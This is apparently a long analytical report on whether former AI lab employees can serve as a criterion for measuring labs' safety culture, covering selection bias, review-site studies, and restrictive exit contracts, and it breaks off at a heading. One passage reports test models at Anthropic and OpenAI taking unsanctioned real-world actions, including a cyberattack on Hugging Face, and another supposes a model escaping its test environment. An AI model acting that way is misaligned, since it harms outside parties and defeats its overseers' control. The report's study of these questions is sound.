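# Former AI lab employees as raters of their labs' safety culture

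## What former employees could add to a measure of safety culture

Safety culture is the set of shared priorities and habits that determine how an organisation treats risk when safety conflicts with speed or profit. An advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency introduced the term in a 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident, as the IAEA (1998) recounts. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Safety Culture Policy Statement* defines it as the values and behaviour of leaders and staff who commit together "to emphasize safety over competing goals".

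The same idea now comes up in arguments about frontier AI companies, often called labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable AI systems. Much of what matters for safety at these firms happens out of public view, in decisions about whether to delay a release and whose objections count. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from disasters in other fields, describes culture as a "permitting frame" that allows a junior pilot to override a senior one when safety requires it. It also warns against treating culture as something a company can install like an operating system. Culture in this sense is hard to measure because permission to object leaves few traces until somebody needs to use it, and most of the people who would notice those traces are company employees.

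Former employees, whether they resigned, were dismissed or were made redundant, have seen from the inside how their lab handled risk, and they no longer work for the people they would be describing. It is less clear whether their accounts are reliable enough to check a measure of safety culture against.

### Too few disasters to predict

The usual way to test a measure of risk is to see whether it predicts accidents. Industries with many similar sites can at least try this. In nuclear power, Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) asked how workers' perceptions of safety culture relate to other indicators of safety. For offshore oil and gas, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, recommended that operators and contractors assess their safety cultures regularly. The results might give early warning of trouble that "lagging" indicators, such as incident rates, show only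 afterwards. Even in these older industries, the link between safety culture and safety is not firmly proven. An NRC report described a widespread belief that safety culture contributes to safe operation, but found the evidence easier to find in chemical processing than in nuclear power.

A safety culture survey can do badly when checked against a single accident. Antonsen, in *Assessing safety culture*, compared a 2003 culture survey on Snorre Alpha, a Norwegian oil and gas installation, with two investigations into a very serious incident there in 2004. Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker (2022), in *'Ladder'-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes*, report that the Snorre Alpha survey mispredicted what the investigators found. They also surveyed a Dutch air force helicopter squadron themselves in 2013. For each of 28 items, respondents read five short descriptions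 of behaviour, in random order and neutral wording, and picked the one closest to their own workplace. Thirty-one of the 76 staff replied. They described a squadron that balanced its missions against safety, spoke openly and learned from earlier accidents. A few weeks later, one of its helicopters hit a light post with its rotor blades while taxiing. The accident investigators pointed to the crew as the cause, and also to a lack of openness and too little priority on safety. They found that a similar accident had happened three years earlier.

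One accident and 31 questionnaires prove little about culture surveys in general. The investigators looked mainly at the crew, and people who know an accident happened will find failings that nobody would have remarked on after a safe landing. So the mismatch between the survey and the investigation doesn't settle which was wrong. It does suggest that honest insiders, as former employees once were, can see their workplace more favorably than an outside inquiry would.

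AI labs offer even less to work with, because there is no series of catastrophes to predict, only incidents. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that models under internal testing at Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unsanctioned actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. But the number of incidents is a poor measure of safety culture, because a good culture could increase it. A lab that looks hard for trouble and admits to it will have more incidents on record than a lab that does neither.

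The small number of labs is another obstacle. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), a study of how the US armed forces check their aptitude tests, treats a correlation of .40 between a test and the outcome it should predict as nothing unusual. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no linear relationship.) With nine labs, a correlation has to exceed roughly .67 to pass the conventional 5 per cent test for ruling out chance. It would take about 25 labs for a correlation of .40 to pass.

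Most third-party assessments of AI companies rely on public information and publicly accessible products, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of these companies. A prominent example is the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, drawing largely on published policies, research and disclosures, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The institute also sent the companies a survey, which five completed. An independent check is more useful because several of the reviewers are well-known advocates with strong worries about advanced AI, though that doesn't make their grades wrong.

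*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) relies even more on documents, since it scores companies on their own written safety policies. One company earned 75 per cent for having "a strong risk culture" because its document mentions embedding risk-aware practices in daily work. Such a score measures how well a policy is drafted. It may also track culture, but the only way to find out is to compare it with something the company did not write.

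### What a criterion has to be

Researchers check a new measure against an independent standard, called a criterion. Work psychologists have argued about criteria for decades, mostly over hiring tests, where they have to decide, for example, what counts as a good mechanic. The National Research Council uses the psychologist Thorndike's 1949 notion of an "ultimate criterion", the complete final goal, which real measures only approximate. For an AI lab, the ultimate criterion might be how the company will act when a dangerous model is also very profitable. Anything researchers can collect today is a stand-in for that. In the Council's view, the value of a validation study depends first on whether the criterion is valid and only secondarily on how strongly the measure correlates with it.

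A usable criterion has to be relevant, meaning that it captures the thing of interest without leaving out a large part of it. Psychologists call such an omission deficiency. The criterion also has to be reliable, so that a different rater or a different week would give much the same result, and independent of the measure it checks. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching text from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, gives the example of a supervisor who knows that an employee did well on a reasoning test and may rate that employee's decisions more highly because of it. This problem is called contamination, and it makes agreement between the rating and the test weak evidence that the test works. The California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection* (2003) also warns researchers against choosing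 a criterion because it is convenient. That warning applies to former employees who post their views on social media, because those views are easy to collect.

Former employees are still relevant raters because they saw which concerns held up a launch and which did not, and they no longer depend on the employer for pay or promotion. A few have worked at two labs and can compare them. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduced the resignation post, in which Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first". A reviewer could not have made that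 comparison from policy documents, though it is one person's view, from one kind of team.

Some old evidence suggests that colleagues notice what a questionnaire misses. *Comparison of 3 Morale Measures* (Webb and Hollander, 1956) assessed the morale of 210 naval aviation cadets by an attitude survey, by self-rating and by pooling the judgements of fellow cadets, then compared each measure with who passed the course and who withdrew. The peers' judgement correlated .90 with the outcome, the self-rating .83 and the survey only .30. However, the cadets were judging individuals they trained beside, and someone who means to quit often tells friends. Former employees would be judging a whole company, and no employee sees all of it.

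Former employees are less certain to be independent of the measure than of the employer. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) includes an indicator called "Reporting Culture & Whistleblowing Track Record", and a lab's track record on whistleblowing consists in good part of what former employees have made public. Checking that grade against former employees' opinions would therefore partly mean checking it against itself. Reading the index before giving a rating also makes the two less independent, because the index may influence the rating. SIOP's general advice to use several criteria when no single one is adequate seems right here.

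There are several objections to using former employees as raters. Many chose to leave, and those who speak may differ from those who keep quiet or stay, which is a form of selection bias. Contracts may also restrict what they can say. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) notes that OpenAI published its full whistleblowing policy only after media reports had revealed highly restrictive non-disparagement clauses, which forbid criticism of the employer. Some former employees are angry and others loyal, and either feeling can bias their judgement. Their knowledge can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, although they count safety culture among the slower-changing things auditors assess. A former employee's account might stay accurate for years, or a single change of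 leadership might make it obsolete.

### Accounts, ratings and what one witness can establish

A public account is what a former employee says without a researcher's prompting, in an essay, post, interview, open letter or court statement. A panel rating is a score that a former employee gives on a fixed scale when a researcher asks for it. The two are easy to confuse, but they fail in different ways.

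Public accounts by former employees can be vivid, but the writers choose what to discuss. Jan Leike co-led the OpenAI team that worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. On leaving in 2024, Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Nolan (2025) recounted in *Another OpenAI researcher quits*. That statement is directly about OpenAI's safety culture. Steven Adler, a safety lead who left OpenAI later the same year, called the race to build human-level AI "a very risky gamble" and said that no lab had a solution to alignment, the problem of keeping AI working towards human goals. Adler also expected to miss many parts of the job. Most of Adler's comments concern the industry, so a researcher could only guess at a score for OpenAI from them. David Robinson's 2026 essay on leaving OpenAI, covered in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee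 Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), presents the same difficulty.

In a panel rating, the researcher sets the question, the lab and the period, and can approach former employees who never chose to post anything. But a number alone doesn't explain why the rater chose it, and people have to agree to answer.

The kind of claim a former employee makes matters as much as the form in which they make it. An event claim is a statement that a particular thing happened, such as a model under test attacking Hugging Face's systems. One good witness can establish it, and if the logs confirm the account, the witness's anger doesn't matter. A prevalence claim is a statement about how common or typical something is, such as Coxon's remark about what OpenAI's staff have and have not internalised. Establishing that would take a representative sample of the staff, and the colleagues Coxon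 happened to have were not one.

Agreement from other insiders is weaker evidence than it seems. Nolan reported that two senior Anthropic employees publicly backed parts of Coxon's post. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote that staff earnestly believe AI could kill all humans, and that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. A person in that job is well placed to know whether a plan exists. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". That is another claim about how common a view is among staff, and three people who agree are not a representative sample of them. In the posts Nolan quoted, neither Hubinger nor Marks supported Coxon's contrast between the two companies' staff.

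Safety culture consists of shared habits, so measuring it mostly means finding out how common those habits are. Former employees are most useful as sources on specific events, which can show that something went wrong once but not that it was habitual.

### Three meanings of "anchoring"

Former employees could anchor a measure of safety culture by setting the level of its scale, ranking the labs, or supplying facts that any measure must fit. In the July 2026 index, Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. Former employees who set the level would judge whether Anthropic deserves a C+ rather than an A or an F. Those who only ranked the labs would judge whether Anthropic belongs above OpenAI. Those who supplied facts would not grade the labs. They could help establish, for example, that a model broke out of its test environment, and anyone who had given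 the model's developer full marks for containment would then have to justify that score.

Some simple arithmetic shows how much more the first of these asks. Suppose that each score on a panel breaks down like this:

rating = true level + shared bias + individual error

Shared bias is the error common to all former employees of one lab. Averaging over many raters reduces their individual errors but not the shared bias. Suppose that, on a five-point scale, Lab A's true score is 3.0 and Lab B's is 2.5. If shared bias lowers both labs' ratings by one point, the averages will be near 2.0 and 1.5, which are too low but still rank the labs correctly. If it lowers Lab A's ratings by one point but Lab B's by only 0.2, the averages will be near 2.0 and 2.3, and the ranking will be wrong too.

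Former employees' ratings can show the level of a lab's safety culture only if the raters as a group are unbiased or researchers know how large their bias is. Ranking labs is less demanding, because the bias need only be about the same at each lab. People who have worked at two labs help with ranking because their general harshness affects both ratings, though someone who has quit two companies may hold a different grudge against each. Establishing facts is the least demanding use, requiring a credible witness for each event and evidence that someone else can check.

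The first step is to find out which employees leave and which of them speak, what contracts and the law keep them from saying, and how grievance, loyalty and later interests influence what they do say. The next is to examine their ratings and compare their accounts with what came out later. The last is to weigh the evidence from former employees against safety-culture surveys of current staff.

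## Who leaves, who speaks, and how far that skews the picture

Former employees' public statements about a lab come only from people who left and then spoke about it. Most employees have done neither. If unhappy staff are more likely to leave, and the unhappiest of those who leave are more likely to speak, both kinds of selection will make the lab look worse than its staff as a whole would have rated it.

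### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A lab has employed 1,000 people over two years, of whom 900 still work there and 100 have left. Each has a view of its safety culture, on a scale from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). Some of those who left are critical, while the rest have views similar to those of current staff.

| Group | People | Average score | Share who speak publicly | Number who speak |
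|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current staff | 900 | 3.6 | none | 0 |
| Critical leavers | 40 | 2.0 | 20% | 8 |
| Other leavers | 60 | 3.5 | 5% | 3 |

All 1,000 people average 3.53, the 100 leavers average 2.90, and the 11 who speak publicly average 2.41. An estimate of the whole lab's view based on the public accounts would therefore be 1.12 points too low. Leaving accounts for 0.63 of that error (3.53 minus 2.90) and speaking for the other 0.49 (2.90 minus 2.41).

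Separating the two filters helps because they need different remedies. A researcher can deal with the filter on who speaks by finding the 89 leavers who kept quiet and asking them, but the filter on who leaves would remain even if all 100 leavers replied.

The two filters can bias the average in opposite directions. Suppose the speaking rates were swapped, so that 5 per cent of the critics and 20 per cent of the other leavers speak, perhaps because critics fear a lawsuit and contented people like writing warm farewell posts. Then 14 people would speak, with an average rating of 3.29. That is closer to 3.53 than the average for all leavers is, but only because the bias in who speaks partly offsets the bias in who leaves.

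A researcher who knows the speaking rates can correct for them with a standard method called inverse-probability weighting, which counts each speaker as one divided by their chance of speaking. In the original example, a critical leaver had a one in five chance of speaking, so each of the eight critics who spoke stands for five people. Each of the other three speakers had a one in 20 chance and stands for 20 people. The weighted sample has 40 people at 2.0 and 60 at 3.5, which gives the leavers' true average of 2.90.

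Weighting does not recover the 3.53 figure, because no weight can make the 11 leavers who spoke represent the 900 current staff, who had no chance of being in that group.

The correction is also fragile. The three contented speakers carry 60 per cent of the total weight, so if one of them had said 2.5 instead of 3.5, the estimate would fall from 2.90 to 2.70. The estimate also depends on the rates at which leavers speak, which are hard to establish. If critics spoke at 10 per cent instead of 20, each would have a weight of ten and the estimate would be 2.64. Finding out how many critical leavers stayed silent requires asking the silent leavers what they think, and with their answers the weights would hardly be needed.

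The figure of 3.53 is the average opinion of everyone who worked at the invented lab, and that opinion could be wrong about the lab's culture. Selection bias makes the 40 critics a poor guide to what their colleagues thought, but they may still be right about the culture, since they might include the people who worked closest to the dangerous models and saw most.

### Do people with strong views speak more?

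Hardly anyone has measured how former AI lab employees who speak about their labs differ from those who don't, but websites where people review their employers provide a fair amount of evidence about who speaks. The largest of these for research purposes is Glassdoor, where reviewers give employers one to five stars. Some reviewers write unprompted, while others write because Glassdoor requires first-time visitors who have viewed three items, such as salaries or reviews, to submit a review before they can see more.

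Marinescu, Klein and colleagues, in *Incentives can reduce bias in online employer reviews*, compared voluntary and prompted reviews among 188,623 US reviews from 2013 to 2016, adjusting for age, sex, education, length of service and employer size. About 6 per cent of prompted reviews gave one star and 26 per cent gave five. Voluntary reviews were 1.4 percentage points more likely to give one star and 4.3 points more likely to give five. These differences nearly cancelled out, so the average voluntary review was only 0.035 stars higher. Some reviewers counted as voluntary had met the site's demand on an earlier visit and come back later, which probably makes the measured difference smaller than the real one.

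The shift was only 0.035 stars, but the change in who reviewed was enough to reorder some industries. Prompted reviewers ranked consulting above advertising and marketing, while voluntary reviewers did the reverse. Insurance and investment banking also swapped places. Ranking labs by voluntary accounts could be similarly unreliable, because the labs may be no further apart than those industries are.

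Glassdoor can't show what people who never review would have said, so Marinescu and colleagues also ran an experiment with 639 people who did small online tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and had a main job elsewhere. Some could choose whether to review their main employer. Others had to review it or lose their 20-cent fee, and none of this group dropped out. With no extra incentive, two-thirds of the people who had a choice wrote a review. Their ratings averaged about 3.45 stars, compared with 4.02 among people who had to review. If the compulsory reviews fairly reflect what everybody thought, the optional ones were more than half a star too low.

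In the study's Glassdoor data, volunteers were more extreme at both ends and slightly kinder on average, but volunteers in its experiment were harsher. (The draft describes the experiment's voluntary reviews as more negative, while the abstract of the published version of *Incentives Can Reduce Bias in Online Employer Reviews* describes them as more extreme.) Marinescu and colleagues suggest that employers may encourage happy staff to post on Glassdoor, which they couldn't do in the experiment. This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it.

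The Glassdoor analysis included only reviews of jobs people still held, and the experiment asked people about their current main job. So although the study is good evidence that volunteers differ from everyone else, it doesn't show the size or direction of the difference among people who have left.

Aggrieved employees tend to speak up, but fear holds some of them back. Sockin and Sojourner (2020), in *What's the Inside Scoop?*, used 6.6 million Glassdoor reviews to study when reviewers conceal their identity. Reviewers can leave their job title and location blank, and the same person was more likely to do so when writing a more negative review. Among one- and two-star reviews, current employees were 3.2 percentage points more likely than former employees to omit their job title and 4.1 points more likely to omit their location. Reviewers also concealed more about themselves when the employer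 was smaller, which makes it easier to guess who wrote a review.

Sockin and Sojourner conclude that criticism of employers is under-supplied and that most of it may go unwritten. Their data can't include unwritten reviews, so they infer this, reasonably, from how carefully people write the reviews they do post. For AI labs, it suggests that leavers should be freer to criticise than current staff but still constrained, especially if they have signed a contract restricting what they say or hope to work in the same small industry again. Even if a specialist from a team of 30 leaves their job title off a public post, former colleagues will still know who wrote it.

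Readers also influence which accounts get attention. Sockin and Sojourner found that, for each extra star a reviewer gave, the share of readers' votes calling the review helpful fell by 8.8 points. People choosing a job want to be warned about problems. Reporters covering AI have a similar preference, so a resignation letter about reckless racing will get more coverage than one that cites family reasons. A researcher who finds public accounts through the news therefore has a sample skewed by that preference as well as by the two filters.

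### How much lower do former employees rate?

In ordinary companies, former employees give lower ratings than current employees. Cloos (2021), in *Employer Review Platforms*, collected ratings of large German employers on Kununu, the main review site in German-speaking countries. Across 111 companies, current employees gave an average of 3.71 stars and former employees gave 3.33. The gap appeared in every industry Cloos examined.

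That difference of 0.38 is a useful check on the invented lab, where leavers rated the lab 0.70 points lower than current staff did. If the invented lab had the German gap and one in ten employees still left, the first filter would lower the average rating by 0.34 points instead of 0.63. However, the German former employees were volunteers, so the 0.38 already includes some of the second filter's effect.

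A much larger comparison had a similar result. In the 2023 blog post *When flawed statistical & causal reasoning leads to a valid conclusion anyway*, Stehlík charted Glassdoor ratings from 792,390 people at 165 companies, then modelled a random 300 ratings from each company. Former employees gave lower ratings in every category, with the smallest gap for pay and benefits and the largest for culture and values. Their odds of giving a higher rating were about 70 per cent of a current employee's at the same company for pay, and about half for culture.

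Of Glassdoor's rating categories, "Culture and values" is the closest to safety culture, though it has little to do with how a company handles dangerous technology. It is also the category where ratings depend most on who gives them.

At least three things could explain the gap, and they have different implications for using leavers as a criterion. Dissatisfied people may be more likely to leave, which is Cloos's explanation. People may also speak more frankly after they leave. Or current employees may inflate their ratings, out of loyalty or because the company has asked them to. Only the first explanation makes leavers the less representative group, while under the other two, current employees' ratings need correcting.

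There is some evidence that Glassdoor ratings are inflated. Martirosvan and Kamdar (2025), in *How Verification Mechanisms Alter Cultural Signals in Employer Reviews*, compared Glassdoor with Blind, a forum that requires a work email address but keeps the writer anonymous. Across 304,048 reviews, 37.7 per cent of those on Glassdoor gave five stars, compared with 22.0 per cent on Blind. One-star reviews were also rarer on Blind, at 4.1 per cent against 6.1 per cent on Glassdoor. For Amazon alone, the average rating was 3.78 on Glassdoor and 3.31 on Blind, and one-star reviews were slightly more common on Blind. They also cite a *Wall Street Journal* investigation which found that several companies had produced sharp spikes in five-star Glassdoor reviews by soliciting them from enthusiastic staff. But Blind is also more conversational and has a mostly tech audience, so verification may explain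 only part of the difference.

A researcher would need ratings from the same people before and after they left to separate these explanations. A drop in scores when people left would suggest frankness or resentment, while scores that were already low a year earlier would suggest that unhappy employees leave. Cloos and Stehlík each compared different people at one point in time, so neither could distinguish between the explanations.

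Another approach is to test whose ratings predict an outcome. In *Crowdsourced employer reviews and stock returns*, Green, Huang and colleagues (2019) used more than a million Glassdoor reviews to test whether changes in a company's rating predicted its share returns. Each quarter they sorted companies by how much their rating had changed, then compared the returns of the biggest improvers and biggest decliners over the next three months. When they used only current employees' reviews, the improvers' returns were 0.88 percentage points a month higher, after adjustment for common market factors. With former employees' reviews, the difference was 0.28 points and could easily be due to chance.

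Green and colleagues had expected this, because current employees see what is happening now. It suggests that former employees' knowledge becomes outdated, though I wouldn't rely on it heavily for labs.

The figure for former employees is so imprecise that the two groups might not differ. A company's next quarterly results are also very different from its attitude to risk.

People who leave an employer are not necessarily critical of it. *An assessment of organisational culture in Australian hospitals using employee online reviews* found that 75 of 102 reviews were positive, and that some former employees regretted having to quit for personal reasons. People also leave AI labs for ordinary reasons, such as a partner's job, illness, boredom or a better offer. Those who do have less cause to publish an essay about leaving, so a researcher who relies on essays will miss them.

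### Staying is a filter too

Current staff are not a neutral baseline for judging leavers, though this report has so far treated them as one. In his 1987 attraction-selection-attrition theory, the psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed that people apply to organisations that suit them, organisations hire people who seem to fit, and those who turn out not to fit tend to leave. Over time the people who remain grow more alike, and their shared outlook becomes much of what outsiders call the culture.

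If that is right, a lab's score can rise when worried employees leave. In the invented example, the average rises only slightly, from 3.53 with everyone included to 3.6 among those who stayed. The effect can be far larger within a single team, which matters given OpenAI's recent past.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, told a reporter in August that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems able to do most economically valuable work. About 16 were left, according to *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). Kokotajlo described the departures as uncoordinated, with people "sort of individually giving up". Those who had left included John Schulman, a co-founder, and Leike and his co-lead, Ilya Sutskever.

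As a hypothetical example, say the 14 who left a team of 30 would each have rated their company 2.0, and the 16 who stayed would each rate it 3.5. The departures alone would raise the team's average from 2.80 to 3.50. Surveys taken before and after would show a marked improvement in safety culture even if nobody at the company did anything differently.

Kokotajlo's figures are one former employee's estimate for 2024. By his count, the group lost nearly half its members in several months, but without the departure rate for the company's other researchers over the same period, readers can't tell whether safety staff were leaving unusually fast. It is also somewhat unclear who belonged to the group. Goldman reported that after OpenAI dissolved Leike's team, some of its members moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects. Kokotajlo could not speak for everyone's reasons for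 leaving, and an OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its record of providing safe systems.

Two years of hiring and departures since then could have changed the balance in either direction. To use retention as evidence now, a researcher would need dated records for every lab that distinguish transfers between teams from exits.

Kokotajlo's more lasting argument in the interview was that, for people who stay at a company, what counts as a reasonable view depends on what the majority thinks and on the incentives they face. This is close to Schneider's theory and comes from someone who had watched a majority form, but a person on the losing side of an argument might be expected to say the same. Either way, it gives a reason for wanting leavers' ratings *because* they are unrepresentative of current staff, since they may preserve a view that current staff no longer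 hold.

Remaining employees' ratings don't always rise after colleagues leave. According to HR Dive's *Layoffs lead to decline in Glassdoor ratings*, current employees' ratings fell right after their company announced layoffs and had not fully recovered two years later. The best-rated companies lost 0.22 stars in the first six months, while the worst-rated lost only 0.02. Layoffs frighten the employees who remain, whereas a resignation on principle may leave colleagues shaken, relieved or indifferent. So the theory gives a reason to distrust a score that rises after many employees leave, but it doesn't establish that the score will rise.

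The attraction part of the theory also works between labs. Leike and Schulman both went from OpenAI to Anthropic. When worried people move from one lab to another, the first lab's staff become less worried on average and the second lab's become more worried. The second lab might then score lower on a safety culture survey because its staff are harder to satisfy.

### Why counting critics cannot rank the labs

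Public accounts are spread very unevenly across labs. Leike, Adler, Kokotajlo and Robinson all left OpenAI, and Coxon, who left Anthropic, had previously worked at OpenAI. The pattern was already visible in June 2024, when 13 people signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter asking AI companies to let their staff raise concerns. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees. The other two were a current and a former Google DeepMind employee, one of whom had also worked at Anthropic. No signatory listed Meta or xAI as an employer.

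The number of public critics a lab produces depends on how many people it employs, how many leave, what share of the leavers are critical, and what share of those critics speak publicly. Only the third factor has much to do with safety culture, and even that also depends on whom the lab hired. These counts are therefore a poor basis for ranking OpenAI last on safety culture and Meta and xAI near the top.

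Two more invented labs have 100 leavers each. At Lab A, 40 are critical and 20% of those critics speak publicly, so the public hears from eight. At Lab B, 60 are critical but only 5% of them speak publicly, so the public hears from three. Lab B looks much better even though it has 50% more critics. Dividing the number of public critics by the number of employees would not help, because the distortion comes from the difference in speaking rates.

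Speaking rates probably differ between real labs, because contracts differ and so does the attention a resignation attracts. Labs also differ in whom they hire. Goldman noted that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist, was among the prominent researchers who thought the AI safety community's fears for humanity were overblown. A company whose scientific leaders take that view will probably attract fewer people who would later resign over those fears. Such a company could have few worried leavers because it handles risk well, or because it employed few people who were looking for risk.

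Goldman reported that OpenAI had recruited a large number of researchers to study long-term safety. That gave it more people who might eventually accuse it of neglecting the subject, so in a sense it has some of its critics because it once took the problem seriously.

None of this makes former OpenAI employees' accounts less credible as evidence of particular events, and a burst of resignations from one team is a sensible reason to investigate. But silence from former employees of other labs doesn't show that those labs have a good safety culture.

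### Reaching the people who say nothing

Researchers could, in principle, avoid most of the damage from the second filter. They should start with a list of everyone who left during a fixed period, drawn from the lab's employment records and including people who were dismissed or made redundant. The list should give each person's team, seniority, length of service and departure date. If the lab refused to share it, researchers could build a rougher one from professional networking profiles and the author lists of papers, but that would favour research staff and miss many people in security, operations or policy.

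The lab should not choose whom to invite, because it could leave out its critics. Everyone on the list should get the same invitation, including people who have already given several interviews and people who have left the field. Employment records can easily confirm that respondents worked at the lab. Blind's method of verifying people through their work email would not work here, since former employees no longer have a work address.

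Payment helps, if the mechanical workers of Amazon's marketplace are any guide.

In Marinescu and colleagues' experiment, adding a 15-cent bonus to the 20-cent fee raised the share of people who agreed to review from 66.7 to 83.9 per cent. A 5-cent bonus had no effect. With the larger bonus, optional ratings were about 0.3 stars below compulsory ones, compared with nearly 0.6 with no bonus. The researchers treat the bias as gone because the remaining gap could be due to chance. But that comparison included only 101 people, so the true gap could also be as large as the original one.

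Former lab employees may be rich enough that no plausible fee would persuade them to take part. Telling people that their review would help others worked almost as well as the larger bonus, raising replies to 81.5 per cent, although the evidence for that increase is weaker. But even among people who were required to leave a review, those who read this appeal gave ratings about a third of a star lower, perhaps because they felt a duty to warn others. An invitation to former lab employees should therefore explain what the study is for without suggesting that the public needs protecting from their old employer.

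Some people still won't reply, and weighting can help a little. If researchers who left in the past year answer more often than those who left earlier, a survey can use the list to estimate each group's reply rate and weight the answers accordingly. But weighting only corrects for differences the list records, such as job and departure date. If critics and non-critics who match on both reply at different rates, the weighted average will still be wrong, and no one will be able to tell from the replies.

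The honest course is to publish how wrong the average could be. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that 60 of 100 leavers reply and their mean is 2.8. The other 40 might all have answered 1, or they might all have answered 5:

lowest possible mean = (60 × 2.8 + 40 × 1) / 100 = 2.08

highest possible mean = (60 × 2.8 + 40 × 5) / 100 = 3.68

These are worst-case bounds. The mean answer from all 100 leavers must lie between them, whatever the silent 40 would have said. The range is wide, from a rather poor culture to a fairly good one. A researcher who assumes that the missing answers average between 2 and 4 can narrow the range to between 2.48 and 3.28, provided they state that assumption next to the result.

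Collecting more replies is a better way to narrow the bounds than adding assumptions. With 90 replies and the same mean of 2.8, the bounds are 2.62 and 3.02. More replies help most when the aim is to rank labs. If 60 per cent of leavers reply at each of two labs, the respondents' averages must differ by about 2.7 points before the bounds stop overlapping. That will almost never happen on a five-point scale. If 90 per cent reply, a difference of about 0.45 is enough.

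## What contracts and the law keep former employees from saying

Some former employees can't answer a researcher's questions freely, even if the researcher has a complete list of them and money to pay them. Many have signed contracts that limit what they may say about the lab, and whistleblower laws lift those limits only for certain people reporting certain things to certain authorities.

### Which statements each contract removes

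A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids people to reveal an employer's confidential information, which can be defined broadly. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Hostead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) mentions an online template that covers anything not generally known to the public whose disclosure could reasonably be expected to harm the company's business. Under that definition, the news that a lab had cut a safety test short would be confidential because it could harm the lab's business.

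A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism even if it is true and reveals no secret. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) quotes one in which the employee promises never to make any statement, written or oral, that disparages the company or its directors, officers or employees.

The two contracts remove different statements, as these invented examples show.

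| What a leaver might tell a researcher | Under an NDA | Under a non-disparagement agreement |
|---|---|---|
| "Managers cut testing of an unreleased model from six weeks to one." | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| "Launch dates mattered more than safety there." | Usually allowed | Forbidden |
| "The lab quietly shelved a model because it was unsafe." | Forbidden | Allowed |
| "I thought the lab took safety seriously." | Usually allowed | Allowed |

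An NDA keeps former employees from sharing confidential details, whether flattering or unflattering, so it most limits claims about specific events. A non-disparagement agreement blocks only criticism, so what former employees still say is more favorable on average. A panel rating of 2 out of 5 reveals no secrets, but a cautious lawyer might well call it disparagement.

Vested equity is the shares, or share-like units, that an employee has already earned. Threatening to cancel it doesn't itself forbid anything, but it can push people into signing one of the other agreements and makes breaking that agreement far more expensive. Someone with most of their savings at stake will probably also avoid statements that the contract allows, because they can't be sure how a court would interpret it.

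### OpenAI's exit terms in 2024

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement with both kinds of restriction. It barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity. Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who left that April, refused to sign. The New York Times later reported that the equity Kokotajlo had been prepared to lose was worth about $1.7 million, most of the researcher's net worth.

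Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said that the provision should not have been in any document and that he was surprised to learn of it. A few days later, Vox published company documents, some signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power to cancel former employees' equity or stop them from selling it. OpenAI then told former employees in writing that it would not cancel vested equity, and released them from their non-disparagement obligations unless these were mutual.

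Even if Altman was right that OpenAI never took anyone's equity, that is little evidence of how many people the threat kept quiet, because an effective threat doesn't have to be carried out. The secrecy clause made silence even harder to interpret, since outsiders couldn't tell former employees who had no complaints from those who had signed away the right to complain.

The release also makes public accounts from before and after May 2024 harder to compare. If more former OpenAI employees criticised the company after that date, its culture might have got worse, or people might have been saying what they had thought for years. A researcher who charts these accounts over time needs to mark the date of the release.

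The "Right to Warn" letter followed on 4 June 2024. Its signatories asked AI companies for four commitments:

- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and not to retaliate by withholding vested economic benefits
- to set up an anonymous way for current and former employees to raise risk-related concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
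- to support open criticism, including in public, as long as it protects trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

The fourth goes furthest, because it would let people break an ordinary NDA as a last resort. The signatories argued that existing whistleblower protection was inadequate because it focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

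All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously, but five of the seven former employees who signed gave their names. This is what we would expect if leaving makes people freer to speak, though not completely free. It is weak evidence, because it comes from only eleven people, all of whom chose to sign.

### What leavers sign now

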